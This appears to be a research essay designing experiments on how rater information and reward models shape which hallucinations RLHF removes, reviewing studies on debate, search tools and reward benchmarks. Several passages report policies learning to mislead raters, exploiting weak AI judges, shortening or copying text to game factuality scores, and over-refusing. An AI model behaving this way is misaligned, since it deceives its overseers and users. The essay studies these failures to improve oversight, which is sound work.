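A crossed design varies checkability and error type independently. Researchers train four policies from the same checkpoint on the same mixture of source-based tasks and closed-book questions, changing only what the raters see. Raters work with or without the source on source-based tasks, and with or without an answer sheet on closed-book questions. Each policy is trained under one of the four resulting combinations, and always receives the source but never the answer sheet. Researchers then test every policy for both source-contradicting errors and knowledge-gap errors.

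The table applies the invented example to each arm, with *d* set to 0.9 for raters who have the relevant information and 0.55 for those who don't, and with abstention scoring no better than an error. Each pair gives the source-contradicting error rate, then the knowledge-gap error rate. Both start at 90%.

| What raters see | Checkability alone | Error origin alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and answer sheet | 50% / 50% | 50% / 78% | 50% / 78% |
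| Source only | 50% / 88% | 50% / 78% | 50% / 90% |
| Answer sheet only | 88% / 50% | 50% / 78% | 88% / 78% |
| Neither | 88% / 88% | 50% / 78% | 88% / 90% |

"Source only" is closest to ordinary practice, and there all three accounts predict much the same result.

The "answer sheet only" arm is more useful, though no developer would train a product this way. If checkability matters enough, knowledge-gap errors will fall more than the other errors, reversing the usual order. If only the error's origin matters, the order will stay the same. The arm with both kinds of information shows whether any difference remains once raters can check everything.

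The last column shows a more reasonable version of "error origin alone", an extreme position that few people would defend because it implies that training reduces an error equally well whether or not raters can detect it. In the last column, checking helps with both error types but less with knowledge gaps. Giving raters the relevant information lowers source-contradicting errors by 38 points and knowledge-gap errors by 12. The main purpose of the experiment is to estimate those two effects.

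How raters score abstention could change the experiment's result. If informed raters preferred abstention to an error 9 to 1, the last column would show 50% / 50% in the top row, as in the first column. The researchers should therefore fix the scoring of abstention in advance, and ideally run the experiment under both rules. They should also report right, wrong and abstaining responses separately, because a supporter of the error-origin view could fairly point out that 50% errors with 50% right answers differs greatly from 50% errors with 10% right answers.

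### Keeping the arms comparable

Raters in every arm should judge the same initial pairs of responses for about the same time, and the two tasks should include similar numbers of pairs containing an error. Otherwise the experiment would repeat a weakness of the GPT-4 comparison, where the two kinds of hallucination had different training data.

The researchers also need to measure *d* in each arm because, as Casper and colleagues note, raters who have all the information may in effect use only part of it if they lack time or care. Small differences in *d* near the top of the scale have large effects. If raters reach *d* = 0.9 with a long document and *d* = 0.97 with an answer sheet, the formula predicts error rates of 50% and 22% for the same kind of error. The answer sheet would then make knowledge-gap errors look easier to train away than they are. The researchers could correct for this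 by reversing about 7% of the answer-sheet judgements at random, which lowers *d* from 0.97 to 0.9.

A single measure of rater accuracy can still hide whether raters tend to reject good answers or accept bad ones. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight AI judges on whether citations supported their claims. The judges wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of the sound citations, and judges with similar overall accuracy could differ considerably in which way they erred. A judge that rejects too many good answers may teach a policy to abstain, while a lenient one may teach it to guess. This can happen within a narrow category. In one of Yue's experiments, a judge rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the trained model refused 98% of new questions of that type. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal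 the problem.

*d* may also change during training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that time-limited raters accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF than before. The experimenters should therefore measure *d* again on responses from the trained policies.

If raters judge without the source but the reward model receives it, the reward model may attribute their choices to features of a text they never saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes avoiding this mismatch by giving the reward model only what the human saw. That is the cleaner choice for the arms that withhold information, although a developer's reward model might well receive the whole prompt. An extra arm that gives the reward model the whole prompt could test whether this difference matters.

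Every arm should get the same number of training steps and the same β. Distance from the checkpoint is harder to handle. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that changing the KL penalty did not change how good a policy was at a given KL distance from its start. The penalty acted like early stopping, though the paper cautions that this result may depend on the training settings. Policies at different distances may therefore be at different stages of the same process, and anyone comparing them directly could mistake that for an effect of the raters' information.

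But forcing the distances to be equal could erase the effect the experiment is meant to detect. In the two-outcome example, moving from 90% errors to 50% means a KL divergence of 0.51. Any policy that has moved that far toward fewer errors has 50% errors, whatever its raters saw. Real policies can also move by changing tone or formatting, so the problem is less severe in practice. It seems best to compare the arms at equal training budgets and also plot each arm's error rate against its distance, rather than rely on a single matched distance.

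A policy can make fewer errors by writing less. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an apparent improvement in factuality that came largely from shorter responses, while the model used its source material no better than before. Policies that stay close to the checkpoint may be especially prone to this, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a small KL budget made models rely more on simple features such as length.

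Counting errors per claim as well as per response helps distinguish greater accuracy from fewer claims. A policy that goes from two errors in ten claims to one error in five claims has halved its errors per response without becoming more accurate. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reported a 10% reduction in hallucinations and checked for this effect. The trained policy averaged 63.4 checkable claims per response and the original model 63.6, so the reduction did not come from making fewer claims.

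In source-based tasks, a model can also take a shortcut by copying the source. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) reports that a model started to reproduce the prompt verbatim when its developers penalised unsupported content. A copied passage rarely contradicts its source, so the experiment should record how much of each response is copied and whether the response still does the task.

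One grader, with access to every source and answer, should mark all the final tests and take no part in training. This separation matters because, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against small AI judges eventually earned very high scores from those judges, while a stronger independent judge scored them lower and lower. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a similar separation, varying the judge used in training and keeping a larger model solely for evaluation.

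The researchers should also run the untrained checkpoint on the final test. If they pick questions it got wrong once, and it gets some of these wrong only half the time, it will answer many of those correctly on a second attempt without any training. Without a fresh baseline, this improvement would look like suppression.

### Why the comparison needs a lot of data

An experiment that asks only whether showing raters the source reduces source-contradicting errors has two rates to compare. The usual formula for the number of test items per arm, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, is

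n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For error rates of 30% and 20%, this comes to about 290 items per arm.

The crossed design also asks whether information helps more with one type of error than with the other. This is an interaction, a difference between two differences:

(source errors, source withheld − source shown) − (knowledge-gap errors, sheet withheld − sheet given)

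Each of the four rates adds sampling error. If the second pair is about as variable as the first, the variance doubles, and detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 580 items per cell, or roughly 2,300 in total. A 5-point interaction would take four times as many. Two policies can share a cell if the unrelated information makes no difference, for example if giving raters the answer sheet does not affect source-contradicting errors. The four-policy design can test this.

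Adding test items does not reduce variation between training runs. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets things like the order of the data, can end with different error rates. If those rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two policies with one run each has a standard error of 4.2 points, before any sampling error from the test. With three runs per policy, the standard error falls to 2.4 points. A 10-point difference between single runs is therefore weak evidence, however many questions the test includes.

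The researchers also have to choose a scale before they see the results. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, subtracts the relative error reduction for hard-to-verify hallucinations from the reduction for obvious ones. Relative error reduction is the same as the suppression rate, so this measure would suit the question here. But it may give a different result from a comparison in percentage points when the starting rates differ.

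### How close published experiments come

No published study appears to have run all four arms. The closest is probably *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a shopping assistant before and after RLHF. The assistant could see a table of product features that the customer could not. In the table, the feature the customer wanted was marked present, marked absent or left blank. Claiming a feature marked absent is a source-contradicting error. Claiming one left blank resembles a knowledge-gap error, although the information is missing from the table rather than from the model's memory. The raters were simulated customers who gave their ratings without learning the truth, so the study corresponds to the "neither" arm.

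Both errors became much more common.

| Assistant claims the feature when the table | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in points | Rise as a ratio | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the entry blank | 20.9% | 84.5% | 63.6 | 4.0 times | 20.6 times |
| says the product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% | 56.1 | 5.8 times | 15.8 times |

Liang and colleagues compared odds and concluded that RLHF amplified false claims more when the truth was unknown. The same holds in percentage points. On the ratio scale, which the suppression rate uses, source-contradicting claims grew more, so the interaction depends on the scale. Blind feedback made both kinds of error much worse on every scale, which means that having the truth in its context did not protect the model.

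Other studies cover parts of this design. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues used the same kind of shopping task and varied whether simulated raters learned how the purchase turned out, thereby changing the raters' information on a source-based task. Yue tested the closed-book half, comparing rewards from an answer key with rewards from AI judges of differing quality. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also focused on errors about the world, using a reward that checked responses against retrieved documents. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained on both error types but always checked claims against the supplied text or search results, so it has no condition in which the rater lacks this evidence.

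Combining these results can't replace the missing experiment, because the studies differ in their starting models, their rewards and how they count errors. The full design looks affordable at a small scale. Four arms with five seeds each would need 20 runs, and Yue carried out 814 reinforcement learning runs on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Collecting judgements from human raters would probably cost more than the training.

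## What raters catch with and without sources and tools

Without training a model, researchers can test whether better information improves checkability. They keep the responses fixed, change what raters can consult, and count how often the raters are right. This gives a direct estimate of *d*, the rater's chance of preferring the accurate response, or of a closely related quantity.

### Hiding the source

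The clearest results come from reading comprehension. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) took questions about science-fiction stories that were typically around 7,000 tokens long and paired each right answer with the most tempting wrong one. AI raters given only the question and the two answers picked the right one 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Those also given the story picked it 92.5% of the time.

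Under the Bradley–Terry rule, those figures correspond to a score gap of −0.1 without the story and 2.5 with it. If a model starts with a 90% error rate and β = 1, its predicted error rate after training is 91% without the story and 42% with it.

Raters in RLHF usually see more than a bare answer, because a response may include arguments for its answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) imitated this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with a set-up called consultancy. An expert who can read a story argues for one of two answers to a question about it, chosen at random, and a rater who can't read the story asks the expert questions. The expert can quote short passages, and the software marks genuine quotations. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF, because the expert argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive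 Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use, since one person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. Debate, the alternative set-up, adds a second expert who argues for the other answer.

| What the rater could consult | People (Michael and colleagues) | People (Khan and colleagues) | AI raters (Khan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | not tested | 60% | 48% |
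| One expert, arguing for the wrong answer half the time | 74% | 78% | 54% |
| Two experts on opposite sides | 84% | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | about 92.5% (estimate) | 89% (earlier study) | 92.5% |

Michael and colleagues asked raters for their initial probabilities but did not test people's accuracy without an expert. The initial probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so the raters knew they were guessing.

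With a single expert, the main danger was selective quotation. Human experts who argued for the wrong answer fooled raters 40% of the time. In 52% of their mistakes, raters had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. GPT-4 misled raters less often, which may be partly because its developers had trained it to be honest. Raters were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one.

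The researchers assigned these experts the errors they argued for, whereas a model that hallucinates produces its own. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to hallucination by selecting the sessions in which the AI expert argued for the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article. The AI raters were equally convinced whether it was right or wrong, so their approval did little to show which answers were true.

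Kenton and colleagues also repeated the basic comparison on three reading datasets with four AI raters. Every rater did best with the article itself, and all but the weakest did better with debate than with no help.

Even these intermediate results depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, an expert defending a wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported it, and a rater without the story could not tell.

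### Missing errors with the source at hand

Raters who have the source can still miss errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave people a passage of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens and a summary of one aspect of it, and asked them for as many criticisms as they could find. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to detect. Raters found these flaws only 27% of the time.

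This is far below the 92.5% that Khan and colleagues report for AI raters with the story, and differences between the tasks explain much of the gap. Khan and colleagues' raters had a specific question to answer, so they knew what to look for. A rater reading a summary first has to suspect a particular sentence. The writers of the flawed summaries were also trying to fool people, so natural errors may be easier to spot. Even so, a developer can't assume that source-based feedback has a *d* of 0.9 just because raters can see the source.

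Saunders and colleagues then showed raters eight criticisms written by a model. With this help, the raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time. They also criticised 78% of model-written summaries, up from 54% without help. The writers of the flawed summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid with help (71%) as without it (73%), so the raters were not just accepting bad suggestions. But most of the improvement has little to do with hallucination, because the largest increase was in complaints about missing content, while criticisms of inaccuracies rose only modestly.

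The same model wrote the summaries and the criticisms. This can work when the evidence is in the passage, because the model only has to check the passage again. It would probably work less well for knowledge-gap errors, since a model that has no information about who played harmonica on a theme song can't identify the wrong name, although it might flag the name as uncertain. If so, giving raters AI-written criticisms could widen the difference in how easily they can check the two kinds of error, though Saunders and colleagues did not test this.

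Confident wording can also hide errors that a rater could have caught. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had some people check responses for errors and others give overall scores or rate assertiveness. According to Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), the study found that a response's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived in it. Using different people for checking and scoring is a sensible precaution, because someone who has just searched a response for errors may weigh them more heavily in an overall score. Raters in RLHF normally give the overall judgement without first searching for errors, and *d* describes that judgement. A study that only asks people to find errors may therefore overestimate *d*.

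### Checking claims about the world

For open-domain claims, giving raters search results is the equivalent of giving them the source. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people each judge 20 claims as true or false. Half the claims were true, and all came from a dataset whose writers had used Wikipedia to devise statements meant to fool fact-checkers. Each person received one of five kinds of help. The table shows the three main kinds and splits raters' accuracy by whether ChatGPT judged the claim correctly, which it did for 78% of claims.

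| What the rater saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | not given here |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

Passages and explanations improved accuracy by about the same amount, but explanations took raters less than half the time, which would appeal to a company that pays them by the hour. When the explanation was wrong, however, raters were right only 35% of the time, much less often than with no help at all. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a passage, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Training a policy on such feedback would push it toward the helper model's errors.

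Si and colleagues tried to reduce this over-reliance by showing people either ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim or its explanation alongside the retrieved passages. Both methods reduced it, but neither made people more accurate overall than showing them the passages alone.

The passages helped least on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, where people's accuracy rose from 49% to 54%. With 16 people in each condition and wide variation between them, that difference could easily be chance. A small gain is also unsurprising, because ChatGPT had the same passages as input when it gave its verdicts. The ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of all claims, so some errors stayed hard to check even after a search.

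Judging one claim at a time is harder than comparing a true claim with a false one, which is closer to what raters do in RLHF. Under the standard signal-detection model, an unbiased rater who is right about a proportion *p* of single claims will be right about a larger share of pairs:

d = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(p))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula converts 59% to about 63% and 73% to about 81%. Search results would then raise *d* substantially but leave it below 0.9.

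Arguments seem to help less when there is no source to quote from. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about developments in science and technology that few non-experts know well, such as mirror life, and gave the AI experts no hidden passage. Accuracy stayed about the same after people heard from one expert (51% before and 49% after), but rose from 41% to 58% after a debate between two. In Khan and colleagues' story task, people with one expert scored 18 points higher than people with none. The studies differ in many ways, but the verified quotations in the story task are a plausible reason for the contrast.

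AI raters in the same experiments could often answer correctly from stored knowledge. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% before the debate to 90% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. What an AI rater can check depends partly on that knowledge, so a developer can improve checking by choosing a rater with more stored knowledge as well as by adding tools.

### When a better prompt looks like a better tool

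In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis and colleagues tested whether web search helped AI raters compare two longer responses, as in RLHF. They took 100 prompts from LongFact, a set of requests for detailed factual answers, and had GPT-4o mini answer each one twice, usually in about five sentences. They edited one response in each pair by hand, inserting one to three wrong names, numbers or dates while trying to keep the style the same. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other response.

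In one pair, both responses describe the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The less accurate one gives it nine storeys instead of eight and mentions possible sabotage as a cause of the lean. These are not quite minimal pairs, because the two responses also differ in wording and in which facts they include, so a rater might prefer one for reasons unrelated to the inserted errors. The "accurate" response may also contain mistakes that the researchers did not notice.

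The search tool adapts an earlier method for scoring the factuality of a single response. An AI model first decides whether checking facts online is likely to help. If so, the tool splits each of the two responses into individual facts and rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with the name of the thing it refers to. It then searches the web up to three times per fact, and the model judges from the results whether the fact is true. Finally, the model compares the two responses using a list of their facts, each marked true or false.

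| Rater | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| People, when they did not call a tie | 77% | not tested |

The same model reaches 78% without search in the second row, so search may be less valuable than the first row suggests. The two unaided raters differ only in their prompt and in how the researchers extracted the verdict from the output. The simple prompt asks which text is better. The ArenaHard prompt, which comes from a chatbot benchmark, gives much fuller instructions and asks the rater to write its own response before comparing the two texts. Writing a response first may bring out facts that GPT-4o has stored but doesn't use when it chooses immediately.

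The two figures for raters with the tool also come from nearly the same system, because the tool's own procedure produces the verdict whenever the tool is used. The original prompt matters only when the system doesn't use the tool, which happened for 2.2% of these pairs. A rater with this tool is therefore right about 80% of the time, and the apparent benefit is 18 points or 2 points, depending on which unaided rater is the baseline. With only 100 pairs, a 2-point difference could easily be chance.

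Even the 18-point gain may not be entirely due to search, because the procedure also makes the rater consider each fact separately. A useful control would keep those steps but leave out the search results. Findeis and colleagues ran roughly the opposite test, giving GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the procedure, so nothing made it use them. Accuracy did not improve notably on any of four datasets, and with the ArenaHard prompt GPT-4o often stopped giving its verdict in a usable format.

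In the example with 90% errors and β = 1, raters at 63% would bring the error rate down to 84%. The better prompt alone would bring it to 72%, and adding the tool would bring it to 69%. If a training experiment gave one group of raters a search tool and detailed instructions, and gave the other group neither, an improvement that came mostly from the instructions could be attributed to search. Raters in every arm of a crossed design should therefore follow the same instructions and differ only in the evidence they receive.

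Three people also judged each pair. When they chose a response, they picked the accurate one 77% of the time, but they called a tie in 18% of cases. Counting half of the ties as correct lowers their accuracy to about 72%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue may explain why people did worse than the AI raters with the tool.

On other tasks in the study, the value of a tool depended on how well raters did without it. On short answers to TruthfulQA questions, AI raters were already very accurate and search added little. On hard programming problems, unaided raters preferred the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, so they would usually have rewarded the wrong one. This may be because GPT-4 had written the incorrect programs and AI raters tend to favour text like their own. A tool that ran the code raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 31% to 71% and that of the rater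 with the ArenaHard prompt from 38% to 72%. Results on maths were mixed. On one set of hard problems, no version with tools beat the ArenaHard prompt alone, but on another, adding tools raised the accuracy of the rater with that prompt from 88% to 93%.

### From better labels to fewer errors

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, access to the story raised AI raters' accuracy from 48% to 92.5%. In Si and colleagues' experiment, Wikipedia passages raised people's accuracy from 59% to 73%. These results don't establish that source-contradicting errors are easier to make checkable than knowledge-gap errors, because the experiments used different kinds of raters and very different items. Khan and colleagues used questions that careful readers had all answered correctly, and Si and colleagues used claims that people had written to deceive.

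Kenton and colleagues used the same raters on questions with a hidden article and on questions with no source. On the questions with no source, debate gave little or no advantage over answering directly. However, nobody received search results or an answer sheet for those questions, so we can't tell how much either would have helped. A direct comparison would insert both kinds of error into the same responses and randomly vary whether each rater had the source, a search tool, both or neither.

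Such an experiment would still measure only the labels. The results so far show that developers can change how often raters are right, sometimes by a lot, which the checkability explanation requires. We can't tell from these results whether a policy trained on the better labels makes fewer errors. Kenton and colleagues say that their results provide no direct evidence about debate as a training method, because they only prompted existing models.

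One obstacle is that the reward model usually can't search the web. A label can record that the rater preferred the response saying the tower has eight storeys, but the reward model has to infer the reason from the two texts. If it has no information about the tower, it may learn an irrelevant difference in style instead, so better labels won't necessarily make it more sensitive to factual errors.

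Optimising the policy also changes the responses that raters see. Khan and colleagues simulated this by generating several arguments for each expert and keeping the one that an AI model rated most persuasive. With a single expert, stronger selection made raters less accurate, because it helped arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. With two opposing experts, it made raters more accurate. Optimisation can therefore make raters' feedback more or less reliable. The feedback became less reliable in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiments.

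Early studies of training with debate also have mixed results. In one study that Carro and colleagues review, reinforcement learning with a weaker AI rater improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the rater.

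## How strongly reward models penalise each kind of error

Raters' judgements reach the policy only through the reward model, so a second design examines the reward model itself. Researchers measure how much it lowers its score for each type of error, train a policy on those scores, and check whether errors with larger penalties decrease more. This requires training only one policy, compared with four in the crossed design, and it works with existing reward models. However, researchers don't vary the penalties, so they have more alternative explanations to rule out.

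### Two measures of sensitivity

Both measures use minimal pairs, in which two responses to the same prompt differ by a single error. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the accurate response higher. The standardised margin is the average score gap between the accurate and the erroneous response, divided by the spread of scores. The spread is the standard deviation of scores across the starting checkpoint's responses to a single prompt, averaged over prompts.

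The division is useful because reward scores have no natural unit. A gap of 0.5 is large if scores for responses to the same prompt usually differ by 0.3, but small if they usually differ by 5 because of length and tone.

| Invented example | Source-contradicting errors | Knowledge-gap errors |
|---|---|---|
| Score gaps in five pairs | 1.6, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, −0.4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
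| Average gap | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Spread of scores | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Standardised margin | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Accuracy is the same for both error types, but the average gap is four times as large for source-contradicting errors. Whether that matters depends on the training algorithm. If it uses the raw scores with β = 1, an average gap of 0.8 lowers a 90% error rate to about 80%, while a gap of 0.2 lowers it only to 88%. Some algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), first divide rewards by their spread across responses to the same prompt, which would lower both error rates to roughly 86%.

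The earlier formula for the policy's odds of making an error also gives a prediction to test:

ln(odds of error before / odds after) = score gap / β

Researchers can plot the fall in log-odds for each type of error against its reward gap. If only the penalty matters, all the points should lie on the same line. Splitting the two main types into wrong dates, names and quantities would give more points. If the points for knowledge-gap errors lie well below the line, those errors are harder to remove than their penalties predict, which favours the error-origin explanation.

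Measuring the penalty for knowledge-gap errors also requires pairs that compare the wrong answer with "I don't know", because a policy that lacks a fact will rarely produce the right answer. Existing reward models may do badly on this comparison. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that most of the open-weight and specialist reward models it tested were only slightly better than chance on a benchmark of responses to supplied documents. They often scored an attempted answer above an abstention even when the documents did not contain enough information. A reward model like this could reliably score right answers above wrong ones and still train a policy to guess.

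### How to build the pairs

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) contains 889 minimal pairs, each made up of a news summary and a copy with one error added. Crowd workers added the errors to summaries of 200 articles, using the smallest possible edit. For half of the articles they had to produce a particular type of error, and for the rest they could choose the type.

The dataset classifies errors by where the wrong information came from. An intrinsic error uses material from the article. For example, one article valued a drugs haul at more than $105 million and mentioned a seizure of nearly 250 kilograms of cocaine, and the edited summary valued the haul at $250 million. An extrinsic error adds information the article doesn't contain, such as when a worker changed football clubs' quota of "homegrown" players to "foreign" players.

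The researchers then tested 12 automatic metrics that score a summary against a text. On the pairs with prescribed error types, all 12 were less accurate on intrinsic errors, averaging 73% compared with 81% on extrinsic ones. The difference was largest for metrics that count shared words. BLEU, for example, was 52% accurate on intrinsic errors and 76% on extrinsic ones, because an error made from the article's own words barely changes the overlap. BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities, was 92% accurate on intrinsic errors and 93% on extrinsic ones. A reward model that receives the source has much the same task as these metrics, though the metrics themselves are not reward models.

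Researchers shouldn't use extrinsic errors to represent knowledge gaps. Both "foreign" and "$250 million" contradict an article that contains the right information, so both are source-contradicting errors. For knowledge-gap pairs, researchers should start with closed-book questions that the checkpoint fails to answer correctly in repeated sampling. They can then pair its wrong response with a copy that corrects only the false name or date. They can build source-contradicting pairs from the checkpoint's errors in the same way.

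*BUMP* also found that metrics rank differently depending on the measure. BARTScore ranked first of the 12 metrics at scoring the accurate summary in a pair higher, but fifth at separating accurate summaries from erroneous ones across different articles. Q² ranked eleventh on the first measure and second on the other. Accuracy within pairs is more relevant to reinforcement learning, which compares responses to the same prompt. But responses in training differ in many ways besides one error, so a penalty large enough to rank every pair correctly when the error is the only difference can still be outweighed by other differences.

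### Inserted errors and natural ones

Inserting errors into responses is much easier than finding ones that occur naturally, but a reward model may not treat the two kinds alike. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem while building the reward-model benchmark *RewardBench 2*. For its 475 factuality items, they took questions that people had asked chatbots and collected responses from nine language models. They gave the models only the question for some responses, and added a system prompt asking for subtle factual errors for others.

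GPT-4o labelled each response accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers combined one accurate response with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and the researchers discarded the items where it disagreed with GPT-4o, around 30% of the total. A reward model passes an item if it gives the accurate response the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Among the leading models, factuality scores ranged from 67% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 87% for a specialised 72-billion-parameter evaluator.

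Malik and colleagues tried different ways of choosing the inaccurate responses and found that reward models did worst when all the errors were natural, though they do not report by how much. They concluded that reward models are good at detecting induced errors. Their final subset mixes natural and induced errors because natural errors alone would have given too few items.

A likely reason is that a model told to make an error often has the right information and departs from it. For example, one induced response in the dataset, about the rules of cricket, mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six. A natural knowledge-gap error is the model's best guess, so it will probably look plausible to a reward model built from a similar language model. If so, tests with inserted errors would overstate how sensitive reward models are to knowledge-gap errors in particular. Noisy labels are another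 possible reason. GPT-4o and Claude can also miss a subtle natural error, in which case the response labelled "accurate" may be no better than the others.

The filtering drops the items on which two strong AI models disagree, and those probably include many of the errors that raters find hardest to check. A high factuality score on the remaining items is therefore weak evidence that a reward model penalises these errors, which are central to the checkability explanation.

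However, the errors that crowd workers inserted into summaries for *BUMP* were harder for metrics to detect than errors in model-written summaries. On a common scale where 50% is chance, the metrics mostly scored between 50% and 70% on the inserted errors, and between 70% and 84% on an existing set of model-written summaries from the same news source. The crowd workers changed as little of each summary as possible, whereas a model-written summary can contain several errors.

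So the direction of the bias depends on who inserts the error and how. A test that used natural source-contradicting errors and inserted knowledge-gap errors could produce a difference in sensitivity unrelated to either explanation. Researchers should take both types from the checkpoint's own responses and use inserted errors only as a check. Both responses in a pair should also come from the same model, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on.

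### Does a larger penalty mean fewer errors?

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in two uses. The first was best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the policy. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 responses, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance on a range of tests. Of the benchmark's six parts, factuality correlated most strongly with that performance.

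The second use was reinforcement learning, where the benchmark scores predicted policy performance poorly. Nine reasonably good reward models came from the same family as the policy and were trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 50% to 69%, but every policy trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on a set of general tests, up from 54.1 before training. Three reward models built on a different language model scored higher on the benchmark, at 69% to 73%, but their policies reached only 54.5 to 56.4 on the general tests.

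These tests measure general ability, not hallucination, so they don't rule out that a reward model's sensitivity to an error predicts how much training reduces it. But they do suggest that comparing different reward models is a bad way to find out. It is safer to compare error types within one reward model, using responses from the policy it will train. As a quick first test, researchers could use best-of-N sampling and count each type of error in the chosen responses. But this method can only choose from what the policy produces. If the policy guesses a missing fact correctly 2% of the time, 16 responses will include a right answer in only 28% of cases.

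In an earlier study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured both sides of the comparison for different error types. They gave a small model, T5-large, questions and passages containing the answers. Raters marked the exact text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, text that was false or unsupported by the passages, and any missing information.

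The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of the three problems. The factual model received the passages and scored whole sentences, while the relevance model scored parts of sentences without the passages. They then trained the policy on a weighted sum of the three rewards. For comparison, they trained another policy with a single reward model, which had learned from ordinary preferences between whole responses.

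The table shows the error rates that the factual and relevance reward models assigned to the test responses.

| Training | Sentences with factual errors | Parts of sentences with relevance errors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 25.1% | 48.7% |
| One preference reward model | 21.9% | 51.8% |
| Separate reward models, default weights | 18.4% | 48.7% |
| Separate, less weight on relevance | 14.0% | 57.5% |
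| Separate, more weight on relevance | 24.0% | 36.3% |

With the default weights, training removed 27% of the factual errors and none of the relevance errors. The two reward models had similar F1 scores for detecting errors, 0.675 for factual errors and 0.685 for relevance errors. (F1 combines the share of real errors that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are right.) Since the models detected both kinds of error about equally well, the uneven reduction seems at first to favour an explanation based on how errors arise.

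The last two rows of the table show that changing the weight on one reward model can reverse which type of error training reduces more. Wu and colleagues changed the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.4, keeping the starting policy and the three reward models the same. With the lower weight, training removed 44% of the factual errors, but relevance errors rose. With the higher weight, it removed 25% of the relevance errors and only 4% of the factual ones.

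The relevance reward competed with the rewards for completeness and factual accuracy. Adding background from the passages made responses more complete and lowered the share of sentences with factual errors, partly because the policy was copying, but the relevance reward model penalised background as off-topic. In ordinary RLHF a single reward model combines many such preferences, so an error can persist because removing it would also remove something raters like. A confident answer to a question the model can't answer may be an example, if raters also reward helpfulness. Researchers who find that a reward model penalises two kinds of error equally, but that training reduces one more than the other, need to rule out this explanation before concluding that one is inherently harder to remove. One way is to repeat the training with different reward weights, as Wu and colleagues did.

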